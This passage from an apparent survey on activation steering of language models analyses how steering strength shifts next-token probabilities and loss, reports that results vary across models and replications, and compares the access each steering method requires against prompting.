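Choosing the strength is a problem that prompting doesn't have. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses it in a simplified model that turns an activation directly into scores for the next token. The analysis assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. For a mean-difference vector, this gives the steered probability of token z as

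new p(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) ÷ Σ p(y)e^(αM(y))

where the sum runs over all tokens y. M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the target concept minus its average in contexts without it. It is therefore high for tokens that are typical of the concept.

Suppose we steer towards joy, and the next word can be "happy" (M = 1), "ecstatic" (M = 2) or something unrelated (M = −1). The formula gives this curve for made-up starting probabilities.

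| Strength α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Unrelated | Joyful words in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 49% | 51% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 33% | 66% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 15% | 84% | 0% | 100% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at about 54%, near α = 1.7, and then falls as "ecstatic" gains. A word gains probability only while its M is above the current average, and that average rises as probability moves to the most typical words. The concept's total probability keeps rising, but it ends up concentrated on a single word. A moderate strength can therefore give better text than a high one, even though the concept is less certain to appear.

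The theory also predicts the damage to the model's general predictions. For small α, the loss on ordinary text rises by about

½ × α² × (variance of M)

so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the damage. In the example, the variance is 0.44, and the loss rises by about 0.002 at α = 0.1 and 0.009 at α = 0.2.

In tests on eleven language models, the probabilities of most tokens examined did rise and then fall as steering strength increased, and the loss followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength. The share of texts containing the concept mostly rose in an S-shaped curve, as predicted. In some exceptions, a dash or a full stop became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent. At extreme strengths, the added vector outweighs everything else, and the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt.

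These results support choosing α by finding the strength at which the output collapses, then searching lower values for the one that has the strongest effect while keeping the added loss within a set limit. The best value still differs between prompts because each starts with different probabilities. The derivation also doesn't apply directly to query steering.

### The same method can fail on another model

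*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, ACL 2025) tested published steering methods on many models they had not been tried on before, and the results varied widely from model to model. The success of newline steering on Gemma 2 9B is therefore only weak evidence that it would work on Llama or Qwen.

Even repeating an experiment can change the results. Heyman and Vandeputte reran Stolfo and colleagues' code for an earlier steering method on format instructions. Gemma 2 2B followed 39.1% of the instructions, compared with 30.1% in the original paper. For Phi-3-mini, the two figures were nearly the same (29.0% and 30.1%).

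The reliability of prompting also varies between models. In tests by Radevski and colleagues, written instructions for a new combination of three behaviours succeeded in 55.6% of cases on Qwen3 4B but only 21.1% on Gemma 3 4B. A low success rate for steering may therefore be due to the model, and one can judge the method only by comparing it with a good instruction on the same model.

### Who can use each method?

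The methods also differ in the access they require.

| Method | Before use | While the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a suitable wording | sending text |
| Fine-tuning | examples, and permission to train the weights | running the changed model |
| Mean-difference vector, Prefix Steering | texts with and without the trait, and their activations | editing activations |
| SAE feature | an SAE for that model, and a way to find the feature | editing activations |
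| Imitating a prompt | prompted responses, and training through the model | editing activations, in all layers for the best results |
| Steering tokens | responses for each behaviour, and training through the model | inserting a new input vector |
| Prompt highlighting | for some methods, examples for choosing heads | marking words, and editing keys or attention |

People who use a model through a company's website or API can usually send only text, so prompting is the only method in the table available to all of them, though some companies also offer fine-tuning. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can use every method, and so can a company that runs its own closed model. Steering tokens are the easiest trained method to add to an existing service because the model itself runs unchanged.

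Training data is rarely the main obstacle for simple vectors. At the prices reported in *AxBench*, generating all the responses for one concept costs less than a cent. Steering tokens need much more data. Radevski and colleagues collected responses to 50,000 prompts for each behaviour. Both steering tokens and prompt imitation also need a prompt that produces the trait at least some of the time, either on the same model or on a stronger one that writes the examples.
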